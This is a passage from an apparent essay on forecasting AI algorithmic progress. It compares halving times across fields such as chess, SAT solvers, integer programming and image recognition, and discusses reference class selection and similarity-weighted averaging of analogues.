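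Both calculations are correct, but only the first looks like a trend a forecaster could extend, and that trend would end as soon as computation stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme formula in which capability equals training computation T multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of algorithms A. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 has no effect until T grows too. The paper describes the usual assumption of equal gains at every scale as conclusively refuted, a stronger conclusion than the newsletter's.

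Differences in scale can also make a single field look like two. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress could have been only about 20-fold for a model trained with 10^16 operations. Over the same eleven years, that is a halving time of 31 months, compared with 11 months at the 2023 budget. These two halving times differ by a larger ratio than those for image recognition (16 months) and chess (36 months), even though they cover the same field and the same inventions.

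A forecaster needs to know which compute budgets a record covers, how fast they grew, and which older method serves as the baseline. Scale-dependent gains belong in the rate if the forecast assumes that spending on computation will keep rising, but mostly don't if it assumes that computation is capped.

### Adaptation to bigger computers in chess

Christiano raises a similar issue for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation is easy to mistake for general improvement because newer programs play at a level that older programs were never designed to reach.

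Christiano proposes measuring adaptation with two matches, one on the old program's hardware and one on the new program's. In his hypothetical result, the new program beats the old one using 1% of the old hardware's computation, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware's computation to compete. Software has then improved 100-fold at the old scale and 10,000-fold at the new one, and the difference is adaptation. If the programs are 25 years apart, the halving time is 45 months by the first match and 23 months by the second. Christiano expects typical measurements to fall between these two, depending on the hardware. He also notes that the old-hardware match understates progress if programmers have stopped writing for small machines.

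Some evidence suggests that a lot of the improvement in chess programs would have worked on old computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports that Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions, still performed at about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. It estimates that the program would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a processor available in 1994. Records of old programs running on modern hardware are harder to find. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a search through a ratings list that had none. The list included a 1997 version of the program Fritz, but only on old hardware.

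Programs based on neural networks behave more like transformers. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that one of them, Leela, gained slightly more from extra computation than traditional programs did, and played worse than they did when computation was scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a similar result from Karpathy (2022), who found that a miniature vision transformer recognized images poorly when limited to the computation of a 1989 network.

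Neural networks also make it less clear which computation to count. Another commenter observed that the Go program KataGo, running on a single processor core and barely searching ahead, outranks older programs running on large clusters. But counting only the computation used during play omits the training, which KataGo's developers had already done on powerful machines. Christiano wanted to exclude stored knowledge, such as trained networks and tables of solved endgames, if producing it took more computation than the old program's developers had available.

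Koch and colleagues' tests of optimisation solvers and the "time leap" challenge for SAT swapped software between old and new machines, which is close to Christiano's design. Bixby's series used fixed hardware, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on the machine.

### How laboratories choose their computation

An invented example illustrates Whitfill's criticism of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Suppose a model's score rises by one point for each doubling of effective compute, and better algorithms double every laboratory's effective compute each year, so the true halving time is 12 months. Laboratory A's algorithms are half a doubling better than average and laboratory B's are half a doubling worse. Both laboratories double their physical compute every year, but A is confident in its methods and uses only a quarter as much as B.

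| | A's computation | A's score | B's computation | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Year 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 32 | 5.5 |

An analyst sees the computation, scores and dates, but not the difference in algorithms. The analysis goes wrong in three steps:

1. Within each year, B uses four times as much computation as A and scores one point more. The analyst concludes that a doubling of computation is worth half a point, when it is really worth one.
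2. Between the two years, each laboratory doubles its computation and gains two points. The analyst credits half a point to computation and the other 1.5 points to better algorithms.
3. At half a point per doubling, 1.5 points equal three doublings. The estimated halving time is 4 months.

Now suppose A uses the larger budgets and B the smaller ones. A scores 4.5 and then 6.5, while B scores 1.5 and then 3.5. The analyst concludes that each doubling is worth 1.5 points, which leaves half a point a year for algorithms, and estimates a halving time of 36 months, even though algorithms improved at the same rate in both cases.

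Whitfill proves that, under mild assumptions and one technical condition, the error generally runs in these directions. In his formula, the error is also larger when computation grows faster, a particular problem for language models. He doesn't settle which direction applies. Leading laboratories may feel less need to scale up, but companies with the most data may have the best engineers, which would make progress look too slow.

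The bias can affect any estimate inferred from models other people chose to train, including Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition. It doesn't affect Hernandez and Brown's estimate in the same way, because they retrained the networks themselves. The same is true of solver tests in which the researcher decides what runs on which machine. Selection bias could therefore account for some of the unexplained eight-month difference between the two vision estimates, although Whitfill doesn't analyse vision models.

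He suggests that researchers either run experiments in which they set the amount of computation, or look for events that changed how much computation laboratories had without changing the quality of their algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues take the first approach, but their experiments use far less computation than frontier models. For language models, a forecaster currently has to choose between observational estimates at the relevant scale and experimental estimates at a much smaller scale.

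### Algorithms, data and everything else

Three published rates for language models seem to agree, but Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the agreement is a coincidence. Epoch AI gives a halving time of about 8 months for training computation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed at a gain of about fourfold a year (6 months), and the 2025 paper *Price of Progress* estimates threefold a year (about 7.5 months). *Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not training them. Byrnes attributes the 8-month figure mostly to scale dependence, and suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware gains twice.

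Byrnes divides progress into five categories:

- **Learning algorithms.** These include network designs and optimisers. Apart from the transformer itself and the correction to Chinchilla scaling, he puts the gain since 2018 at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That is a halving time of 32 months.
- **Longer inputs.** Some inventions let models handle much longer texts at a practical cost. Byrnes thinks they are important but can't quantify them.
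- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** This work can save a lot of money but has a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- **Data.** Companies pay experts to write training material, filter out poor text and use larger models to generate examples for smaller ones.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Training on human feedback, extended reasoning and the ability to process images have changed what models can do, and Byrnes doesn't think an efficiency factor captures them well.

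Suppose a company adds chips and its utilisation, the share of the chips' capacity it uses, falls from 60% to 40% before its engineers restore it to 60%. Someone could record the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But if the estimate of the company's growth in computation already assumes 60% utilisation throughout, multiplying that growth by the gain counts the same improvement twice. A commenter listed published utilisation figures from 2019 to 2025 that stayed between 30% and 55%, which fits Byrnes's view that this kind of engineering mostly prevents losses as clusters grow.

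These estimates are uncertain. Byrnes has no experience training language models, and he raised his figure for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x after comments on his first version. One commenter listed 15 recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and a member of that team replied that their paper covers only 2012 to 2023.

The halving time depends heavily on which factors a forecaster includes, as one of Byrnes's examples shows. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests, without having checked in detail, that the fall could be split into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisation and eightfold from data.

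| Included | Gain over seven years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5x | 36 months |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40x | 16 months |
| Learning algorithms, data and optimisation | 100x | 13 months |
| Everything, including cheaper hardware | 600x | 9 months |

A single comparison of two models thus produces nearly the same spread as the records for integer programming, image recognition and chess. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same images, so their 16-month figure excludes gains from better data. The closest match for language models is therefore the top row, although the second row happens to give the same number.

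The apparent benefit of better training data also depends on how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues used prediction error on standard texts, which Byrnes expects better data to reduce only slightly. Better data improve scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning much more. The effects of data and algorithms also can't always be separated. One commenter pointed out that when a system generates its own training examples, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself, the better data come from a better algorithm.

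### New capability and cheaper catch-up

Reducing the computation needed for an existing capability doesn't always help anyone reach a new one. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training computation. The apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the computation used to train BERT. A company whose largest training run used 10^25 operations can use distillation to copy that model with much less computation, but not to produce a model better than the original with another 10^25 operations.

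Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. As frontier models improve, smaller models trained on their outputs improve too, so ever smaller models can reach a given level of performance. A commenter objected that distillation should produce a single gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher allows more compression. For example, a student that needs 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score might need only 40 billion with a newer teacher. In that case, the falling cost reflects progress in frontier models as well as any improvement in distillation.

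*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks both for later models that match an earlier capability with less computation and for later models that achieve more with the same computation. The second approach gives 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's capability scale, which can't be converted to a halving time without knowing how much computation a unit corresponds to. If gains depend on scale, the conversion will also differ between an old capability and a new one. The paper had too few starting models across different budgets to test this.

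Forecasters should include gains from training on a stronger model's outputs in the rate of progress if they are predicting when smaller companies will match today's best models. If they are predicting what the largest training runs will achieve, they should either exclude these gains or add the stronger model's computation to the total.

### A checklist before pooling

Few pairs of records match in every respect. In the four-analogue example, integer programming at 13 months and image recognition at 16 match most closely, because both records come from running old and new methods on a fixed task. If two records differ on a point below, a forecaster should convert one to match the other if the data allow it, and otherwise widen its error range before averaging.

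| What must match | How to check |
|---|---|
| Level of performance | Recalculate the halving time at an easy level and a hard one. |
| Amount of computation | Compare old and new methods at the budgets of both dates, and record how fast budgets grew. |
| Baseline | Name the older method and repeat the calculation with a more recent one. |
| Whole systems or separate inventions | Use the measured gain of the complete system, not the product of separate gains. |
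| Who chose the computation | Prefer tests in which the researcher assigned it. Allow for error in both directions in observational estimates. |
| Improvements included | List the contributions of algorithms, data, code and hardware, and keep the same ones in both records. |
| Computation included | Treat teacher models, pre-trained networks and stored solutions the same way in both records. |
| New capability or catch-up | Check whether later systems surpassed the best earlier result or only reached it more cheaply. |

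## Deciding which analogues to admit, and avoiding reference class tennis

Even after matching records so that they measure the same thing, a forecaster has to decide which fields are similar enough to frontier AI to admit, and that choice can determine the forecast. Language models are neural networks trained on data, as in image recognition (a halving time of 16 months, or 9 on the other estimate). They are also commercial software that companies compete to improve, like integer programming solvers (13 months). More broadly, they are algorithms, and the median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample has a halving time of 34 to 143 months, depending on problem size.

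### One case, many classes

Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't show which one is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn wrote about it in 1866. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but that rule often doesn't determine which class to use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the attendees are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is a Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as an attendee, 10% if we treat him as a Scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. Scouts and Canadians are both narrower classes than attendees, but neither contains the other,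 so Reichenbach's rule can't choose between them. Canadian Scouts would be narrower still, but Alfred is the only one. (The totals do settle this particular puzzle. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, and Alfred is the only person who could appear in both counts, so he must have paid. Records of algorithmic progress don't fit together so conveniently.)

The narrowest reference class for frontier language models is the models themselves, but their record is short and disputed, so forecasters looked elsewhere. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem of choosing a class arises under all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief.

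Roth and Tolbert think the problem is less serious when someone makes many predictions of the same kind. A hospital that predicts readmission for thousands of patients can compare two rival models by checking what happens to the patients on whom they disagree. At least one model will prove wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. A forecast of the halving time in one field has no such group to check, so two forecasters with equally good reasons for choosing different reference classes may have no way to settle the disagreement in advance.

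### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The argument over reference classes for AI goes back at least to October 2005, when the economist Robin Hanson started it on a mailing list about future technology. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that AI has no such cases. "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive," he wrote, adding that people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the result.

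Hanson then proposed counting how often the predicted event happened in a class of cases where someone had predicted an event and said that nothing existing resembled it. Yudkowsky objected that anyone proposing this class already has a good idea of what the count will show, and asked why Hanson didn't use the class of predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson conceded that throwing out cases because of which way they would move the answer may bias it, but wrote that unaided judgement is so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

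In *Beware the Inside View*, a 2007 blog post, Hanson asked "what are valid outside views". The next year he offered one for AI. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy doubled in 58 years at first and in about 15 more recently. From these jumps in growth rate, he extrapolated that a further growth mode would double the economy every week or two. He warned readers to "expect to hear excuses why the next singularity is also an exception".

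Yudkowsky answered with *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue in which Plato argues that there is life after death because death resembles sleep. Hanson took this as a dismissal of social science. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy". He argued that economic principles may be deep when applied to human economies, but that applying them to machine minds was a surface analogy.

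By 2010 a LessWrong contributor called taw had taken a third position, putting the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and giving that class a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". He noted that he could join in by comparing self-improving AI to the origin of life, but that the right class would become obvious only after the event. If AI transformed the world suddenly, people would say that it had resembled the origin of life. If the economy accelerated more evenly, they would compare it to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happened, to the prophecies of Daniel.

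He also proposed using the outside view only when the next case differs from the past cases no more than they differ among themselves, as if all of them came "from the same barrel". Experiments that support the outside view meet this condition. For example, students expect to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline but finish 1 day before, as they did last time. Where the condition fails, he would rather reason about causes and accept a vague prediction.

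Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that their real disagreement was about which abstractions to trust. He suggested comparing abstractions by their reliability, ambiguity and track record. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much one could still infer from them.

Both suggestions are useful for algorithmic progress. Without its label, the integer programming record is a vendor's timings, on a fixed set of problems, of commercial programs used for tasks such as allocating aircraft. It is hard to see why that should determine how fast laboratories improve language model training, although it does show that a halving time of 13 months can last for two decades. The four analogues also fail the barrel test. Integer programming, chess and SAT solvers are mostly hand-written search procedures, and they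 resemble one another more than any of them resembles a language model. But Hanson's point still applies. Failing the test makes the evidence weak, and a forecaster with only eleven years of direct data may still want to use it.

### One phrase and many classes

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the phrase "outside view" because its meaning had expanded too far, according to LessWrong's reference page *Inside/Outside View*. The phrase originally meant reference class forecasting, but people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods or distrusting a conclusion because it sounds strange. Each can be sensible, but the experiments with students and deadlines support only reference class forecasting, and the shared name makes the others seem better supported than they are. Kokotajlo wants forecasters to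 say which of these they are doing.

That advice separates three kinds of evidence in forecasts of algorithmic progress. Extending the 8-month halving time for language models is trend extrapolation, and borrowing the rate for chess is an analogy. Sherry and Thompson's 110 algorithm families, sampled from textbooks without regard to their speed, come closest to a reference class in Kahneman and Tversky's sense, but few people would call matrix multiplication or sorting a close match for a language model. Forecasters who use these more precise names can still choose a convenient class, but it is easier to ask them why that class is the best one.

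In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), David Manheim, who has competed in forecasting tournaments, looks for a reference class to estimate Kim Jong Un's life expectancy. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem a better match. Dictators of small nuclear powers who saw Gaddafi die after giving up his weapons programme seem better still, but that class has only one member. Manheim concludes that a reference class always depends on some model of the world, so a demographer and a political scientist will put Kim in different classes. He recommends consulting many models.

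Readers complained that this doesn't tell a forecaster how to choose among reference classes. One suggested weighting them, but warned that the number of possible classes is unlimited, so the weights should have a wide margin of error. Manheim answered that weights were better than nothing but that a good causal model would help more. For example, Tesla's share price had spent 90% of the past year between $200 and $1,000, but that range was useless for forecasting when the price stood at $1,800. If a forecaster instead models the price as a random walk, they need past cases only to estimate its volatility, and the choice of class matters much less.

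Something similar may work for algorithms. If some inventions gain more at larger scales, a forecaster can take from each field only the gain at a fixed budget and model the effect of growing budgets separately. The chess and vision records may then differ less than their halving times do, though nobody yet has the measurements to do this for most fields.

### The quarrel over algorithmic progress

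One objection to Grace's survey is that SAT, factoring and scheduling are narrow, mature problems. Large groups of specialists work on them for small gains, whereas progress in AI has depended more on people who saw a problem differently and found a fairly simple new design. On this view, younger fields of computing would be better analogues for AI.

The evidence for the contrast is mixed. Grace found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in language models to two changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing training budgets. If their extrapolation is sound, this supports the objection. But a forecaster can keep the older fields and treat breakthroughs as a separate possibility, as Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast of when AI could transform the world.

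Integer programming and chess have the longest and cleanest records, which is an argument for using the older fields. That argument hardly applies to the SAT contests in Grace's survey, which cover four years, or to factoring, whose record doesn't convert to a halving time. Younger fields have a different drawback, since a short record may consist mainly of the easy early gains.

Others prefer image recognition as the closest match because it uses neural networks and training computation. Cotra relied on it most. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as saying she chose not to examine Grace's survey in detail for two reasons: it mostly predated the deep learning boom and concerned other kinds of task, and its results were harder to convert into the unit she wanted. Only the first reason concerns similarity. Cotra also gave Christiano's summary of the survey, a range of 13 to 36 months,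 so readers could see roughly what she had set aside.

The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had based the forecast on "one paper about ImageNet classifiers". That is slightly unfair, since the same paper supplied the integer programming figure, but the neural network evidence did come from a single benchmark. Cotra lengthened the halving time because she expected slower progress toward a system that would transform the world, which researchers can't yet work on directly as they can with a narrow, well-defined benchmark.

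*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws the opposite conclusion from the same benchmark. It argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by later standards, and that progress is faster on hard tasks because more improvements remain to be found. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, though, raising the accuracy from 60% to 80% shortened the halving time by only a month. Both sides agree that the benchmark differs from frontier AI, but they disagree about whether its rate of progress is too fast or too slow to apply there. A forecaster who excludes a field for being unlike the one being forecast, or who adjusts its rate, needs to explain both how the fields differ and whether that difference makes progress faster or slower.

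### Criteria for admission

Five kinds of resemblance come up repeatedly in these arguments. They lead to different answers for the four-analogue example, and some of those answers depend on how a forecaster words the rule.

The simplest criterion to check is whether a method is learned. Image recognition systems learn from data, whereas programmers wrote the integer programming and SAT solvers by hand, along with nearly all of the chess programs in Grace's survey. Of these analogues, a rule that requires learned methods therefore admits only image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months. The rule would also admit the other neural network results that Hernandez and Brown reported, which show even faster progress but cover three years or less.

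A field's age depends on which year you count from. Companies were already selling integer programming software in the 1970s, and mathematicians had published the main methods around 1960, but Bixby's series looks like the record of a young product because it begins with early releases of CPLEX, a solver from the late 1980s. Neural networks are likewise decades older than AlexNet. Age also varies within a record. Progress slowed sharply in the early 2000s on Marques-Silva's SAT problems and, if the published figures are all correct, in integer programming too. A forecaster who wants to match on age should use the years of each record in which the field was as old as language models are now. Those may not be the field's opening years, since the transformer dates from 2017.

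A rule that requires a broad task wouldn't favour either end of the range, because it would admit both the fastest field in the example and the slowest. Integer programming covers problems from many industries, and engineers can translate all sorts of problems, from planning to checking chip designs, into SAT. ImageNet classification and chess, by contrast, are single tasks. Supporters of the objection to Grace's survey would answer that none of these fields is broad in the way language is, and that standard would exclude every field.

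Computing power grew at very different rates across fields. It doubled about every 6 months for language models, every 26 months for chess programs and every 53 months for the machines that ran solvers. Of the analogues, only image recognition belongs to an area where computing power grew at a rate similar to frontier AI's.

The criterion of commercial stakes favours integer programming and image recognition over chess programming and SAT solving. Chess programming has had a modest market and many hobbyists, and SAT contests are largely academic, although the chip industry uses SAT solvers. This criterion and the previous one both reflect how much money a field attracts. Some forecasters think frontier AI attracts so much more money than these fields did that no historical reference class applies.

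Grace prefers contests to retrospective surveys because they provide better evidence, not because they resemble AI more closely. This favours the SAT results and, to a lesser extent, the chess ratings.

| Criterion | Integer programming (13 months) | Image recognition (16) | Chess (36) | SAT contests (120) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods learned from data | No | Yes | No | No | Fast |
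| Young when the record began | Depends on the starting date | Depends on the starting date | No | No | Fast |
| Broad task | Yes | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| Computation growing as in frontier AI | No | Yes | No | No | Fast |
| High commercial stakes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fast |
| Independent test, set in advance | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Slow |
| Record of 20 years or more | Yes | No | Yes | No | Neither |

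Four of the five kinds of resemblance favour fast progress, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because all four can admit image recognition as an analogue and two of them track investment. A forecaster who required all five would have no analogues left.

This pattern may reflect a real connection. If money and computation speed up algorithmic research, fields that resemble frontier AI in those respects should progress faster, and their tendency towards fast rates would be evidence about AI's rate. But four fields are too few to rule out coincidence.

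### Safeguards

Writing the criteria down before looking at the rates is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky's 2005 complaint. It helps if the criteria are simple and refer to visible features, because, as a LessWrong comment headed *Meta question here* argues, a simple boundary leaves people less room to fool themselves. The comment uses the example of cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. The class of things people have believed would give them endless life includes both cryonics and the alchemists' elixir. Supporters of cryonics would rather compare it with medical treatments that have an accepted scientific theory behind them, but each extra condition of that kind is a chance to steer the result.

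Suppose a forecaster admits records from any field if researchers tested old and new methods on a common task, controlled for hardware, and covered at least seven years. Among the converted records, this rule admits Hernandez and Brown's image recognition result (16 months), integer programming (13 to 40), linear programming (72) and the SAT "time leap" (56 to 97). It excludes the SAT contests, which cover only four years, and the chess ratings, which mix software with hardware. The admitted records include fast and slow fields, which is reassuring. But the image recognition record covers exactly seven years, so a threshold of ten would have removed the only neural networks in the set. Anyone who knows the records can predict which ones a threshold will remove and choose it accordingly, and most people who make these forecasts now know them. The forecaster could ask someone unfamiliar with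 the rates to write the rule, or publish the result at several thresholds.

The rule for admitting analogues has to apply to every field, including fields nobody had considered, and to every record within a field. Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks, for instance, applied as much to the SAT solver results as to image recognition, and she raised it for both. A forecaster who rejects the SAT results as too narrow has to explain why a test of labelled photographs isn't also too narrow.

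A list of exclusions should give each rejected record, its halving time and the reason for leaving it out. Readers can then see whether the rejected rates all lie on one side of the forecast, which helps them check for Hanson's concern about dropping cases according to their direction. Dropping a field changes the forecast by an amount that depends partly on the weights.

The last safeguard is to let an opponent choose a set. Even if both sides agree on the four fields, they can pick very different records from them:

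| Field | Fastest available | Slowest available |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 13 months | 40 months |
| Image recognition | 9 months | 16 months |
| Chess | Under 10 months | About 240 months |
| SAT | Under 5 months | 170 months |

Every figure comes from a published record or comment, or from a conversion of one. Over five years, each field improves about 25-fold or more on the fast choices, while on the slow choices image recognition improves about 13-fold and the other three fields less than threefold. Some of these picks are poor. Marques-Silva selected his SAT problems to show progress, and the 240-month figure for chess wrongly attributes software gains to hardware. An opponent's set therefore shows which records to examine next, and the quality of particular records is easier to settle than whether AI resembles chess. If a conclusion holds under both sets, the choice of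 analogues doesn't affect it.

Even with all these safeguards, the forecaster can use only the fields that someone happened to measure, and the bias towards fast progress that Grace warned about remains. Writing a rule in advance also can't show that the rule picks out features that affect the rate of progress. Testing that would take many fields with comparable records, and only about a dozen have any record that converts to a halving time. Two forecasters could follow every step, disclose everything and still arrive at halving times of 16 and 60 months, each with a defensible rule.

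## Weighting analogues by similarity

A forecaster who includes only some fields in effect gives each field a weight of one or zero. Similarity weighting allows values in between, so someone who thinks image recognition is the best match for frontier AI can rely on it most without discarding chess or optimisation solvers. The forecaster also has to choose which quantity to average, and in the four-analogue example this choice matters about as much as the weights.

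### The similarity-weighted average

The method comes from case-based decision theory, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler began publishing in 1995. According to *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), they offered it as a complement to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, for situations where nobody can list the possible states of the world. In their theory, a person recalls how similar choices turned out, gives more weight to the closest cases and picks the action with the best weighted results.

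Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity* (2006), apply the idea to estimating a number. Their first example is a homeowner who wants to know what her house would sell for. No other house is identical to hers, but she can average the prices of houses that have sold and let the most similar ones count most:

estimate = (s₁Y₁ + s₂Y₂ + … + sₙYₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Each Y is the outcome of a past case, and each s is a positive number measuring how similar that case is to the new one. If every s is the same, the formula gives the plain average. If s is 1 for identical cases and 0 for all others, it averages only the identical cases. Gilboa and colleagues recommend a weighting between these two when identical cases are too rare to average, as they always are for frontier AI.

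They also prove that anyone whose judgements satisfy four conditions must be using this formula, whether or not they know it:

1. Given any set of past cases, the person can rank all possible values from most to least likely.
2. If two separate sets of cases both make 20 months more likely than 30, the two sets together do so as well.
3. Enough repetitions of one body of evidence can outweigh any other.
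4. When all the past cases have the same characteristics, the person ranks values by how close they are to the plain average.

The second condition matters most, and Gilboa and colleagues show where it fails. Suppose the past cases are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on to (5, 5), and the new case has a first coordinate of 6. Each point alone makes 5 a better guess than 6 for the second coordinate, but together the points lie on a line that gives 6. A weighted average can't exceed 5, because it can't extend a trend beyond the cases it averages.

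This is a serious limitation for algorithmic progress, because no weighting of the four analogues can give a halving time below 13 months, while the best-known direct estimate for language models is 8.4 months. If faster growth in computing power speeds up algorithmic research, language models could well lie outside the range of the older fields. A forecaster who believes this needs to model that relationship, for example with a regression, because adjusting similarity weights can't move the estimate outside that range.

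### From resemblance to weights

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) ask where the similarity numbers come from. One option in *Empirical Similarity* is to score each case on several characteristics, calculate its distance d from the new case, and set its similarity s to e^(−d), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

Three yes-or-no characteristics from the admission criteria determine a field's distance from frontier AI: whether the field uses learned methods, whether its computing power grew as fast as frontier AI's, and whether it has high commercial stakes. The distance is the square root of the number of characteristics on which the field differs from frontier AI.

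| Field | Mismatches | Distance | Similarity | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 2 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Image recognition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 63% |
| Chess | 3 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 11% |
| SAT competitions | 3 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 11% |

Averaging the logarithms of the halving times with these weights gives 21 months. But the scale of the distances is arbitrary. Doubling them all gives 17 months and halving them gives 25, even though the judgements about which fields resemble frontier AI haven't changed. Larger distances move the forecast towards 16 months, the figure for image recognition alone, and smaller ones move it towards 31 months, the unweighted average. A forecaster therefore has to decide how quickly a field's weight should fall as it becomes less similar, which is hard to judge by intuition.

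Gilboa and colleagues suggest estimating the importance of each characteristic from data. They choose the values so that the formula predicts each past case as well as possible from the cases before it, and then test whether any characteristic could be dropped. This works for house prices, where there are thousands of sales, but four fields are too few to estimate the importance of three characteristics. Sherry and Thompson's 110 algorithm families are numerous enough, but they are textbook algorithms that people wrote by hand, so they can't be used to estimate how much it matters whether a system learns from data.

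### Tests of forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested analogy-based forecasting outside AI by asking experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. In their procedure, an expert lists analogous cases, rates how similar each one is to the conflict, and matches that case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't ignore an inconvenient case.

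Experts who didn't use the structured analogies procedure were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used it were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time if they could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That subgroup may have known more about conflicts, so the 60% doesn't isolate the effect of a second analogy. Collaboration between experts didn't improve accuracy.

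*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) later found a smaller benefit. It compared several ways of predicting the impact of rare events, a category that includes conflicts and epidemics. Structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgement.

In 2012, Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer tested numerical forecasts, which are closer to what forecasting a halving time requires. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes one of the tests, on the box-office revenue of 19 widely released films. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other main features, and rated the film's similarity to earlier films. The researchers averaged the earlier films' revenues, using the ratings as weights. These forecasts were on average twice as accurate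 as forecasts based on expert opinion and standard regression, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

Nineteen films is a small sample, and two of the people reporting the result had helped develop the method. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of weighting the films from the benefit of using many of them. The second benefit could be large. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major studio said he typically used one analogue to forecast revenue and had never used more than two.

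The other 2012 test concerned private equity. McKinsey Quarterly describes an experiment of this kind, in which a group at an investment company forecast the return on a current investment by working through its plan step by step. The median forecast was about 50%. The group then listed comparable investments, with their quality and average returns, and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. According to *The outside view*, an online chapter on corporate decisions, the outside view performed better in the 2012 test than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. McKinsey Quarterly doesn't give the investment's eventual return, so its account is evidence that the group was unusually optimistic but doesn't show how accurate either forecast was.

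Experts with direct experience were the best judges of similarity in the conflict test, but people with no expertise beat the experts in the film test. This may be because the conflict experts had to remember the cases themselves, whereas the filmgoers only had to compare descriptions. Someone forecasting algorithmic progress could copy the film design by giving raters descriptions of each field with the halving times removed, so that they couldn't lean towards a fast or slow answer unless they already knew the records.

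A sound procedure can still go wrong if the question is loaded. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming", asking experts with different viewpoints to nominate similar cases. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Describing the target as an alarm favours false alarms as analogies. Similarly, asking raters for fields that resemble "a technology in explosive growth" will produce a set of faster-moving fields than asking for ones that resemble "commercial software".

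None of these tests involved rates of technical progress. They support using several cases and recording the similarity judgements, but they don't show that any particular weights for solvers and chess programs would improve a forecast for AI.

### Weights from data on the target

Bayesian model averaging also produces a weighted average, but it takes the weights from how well each candidate predicts measurements of the target. It has three steps:

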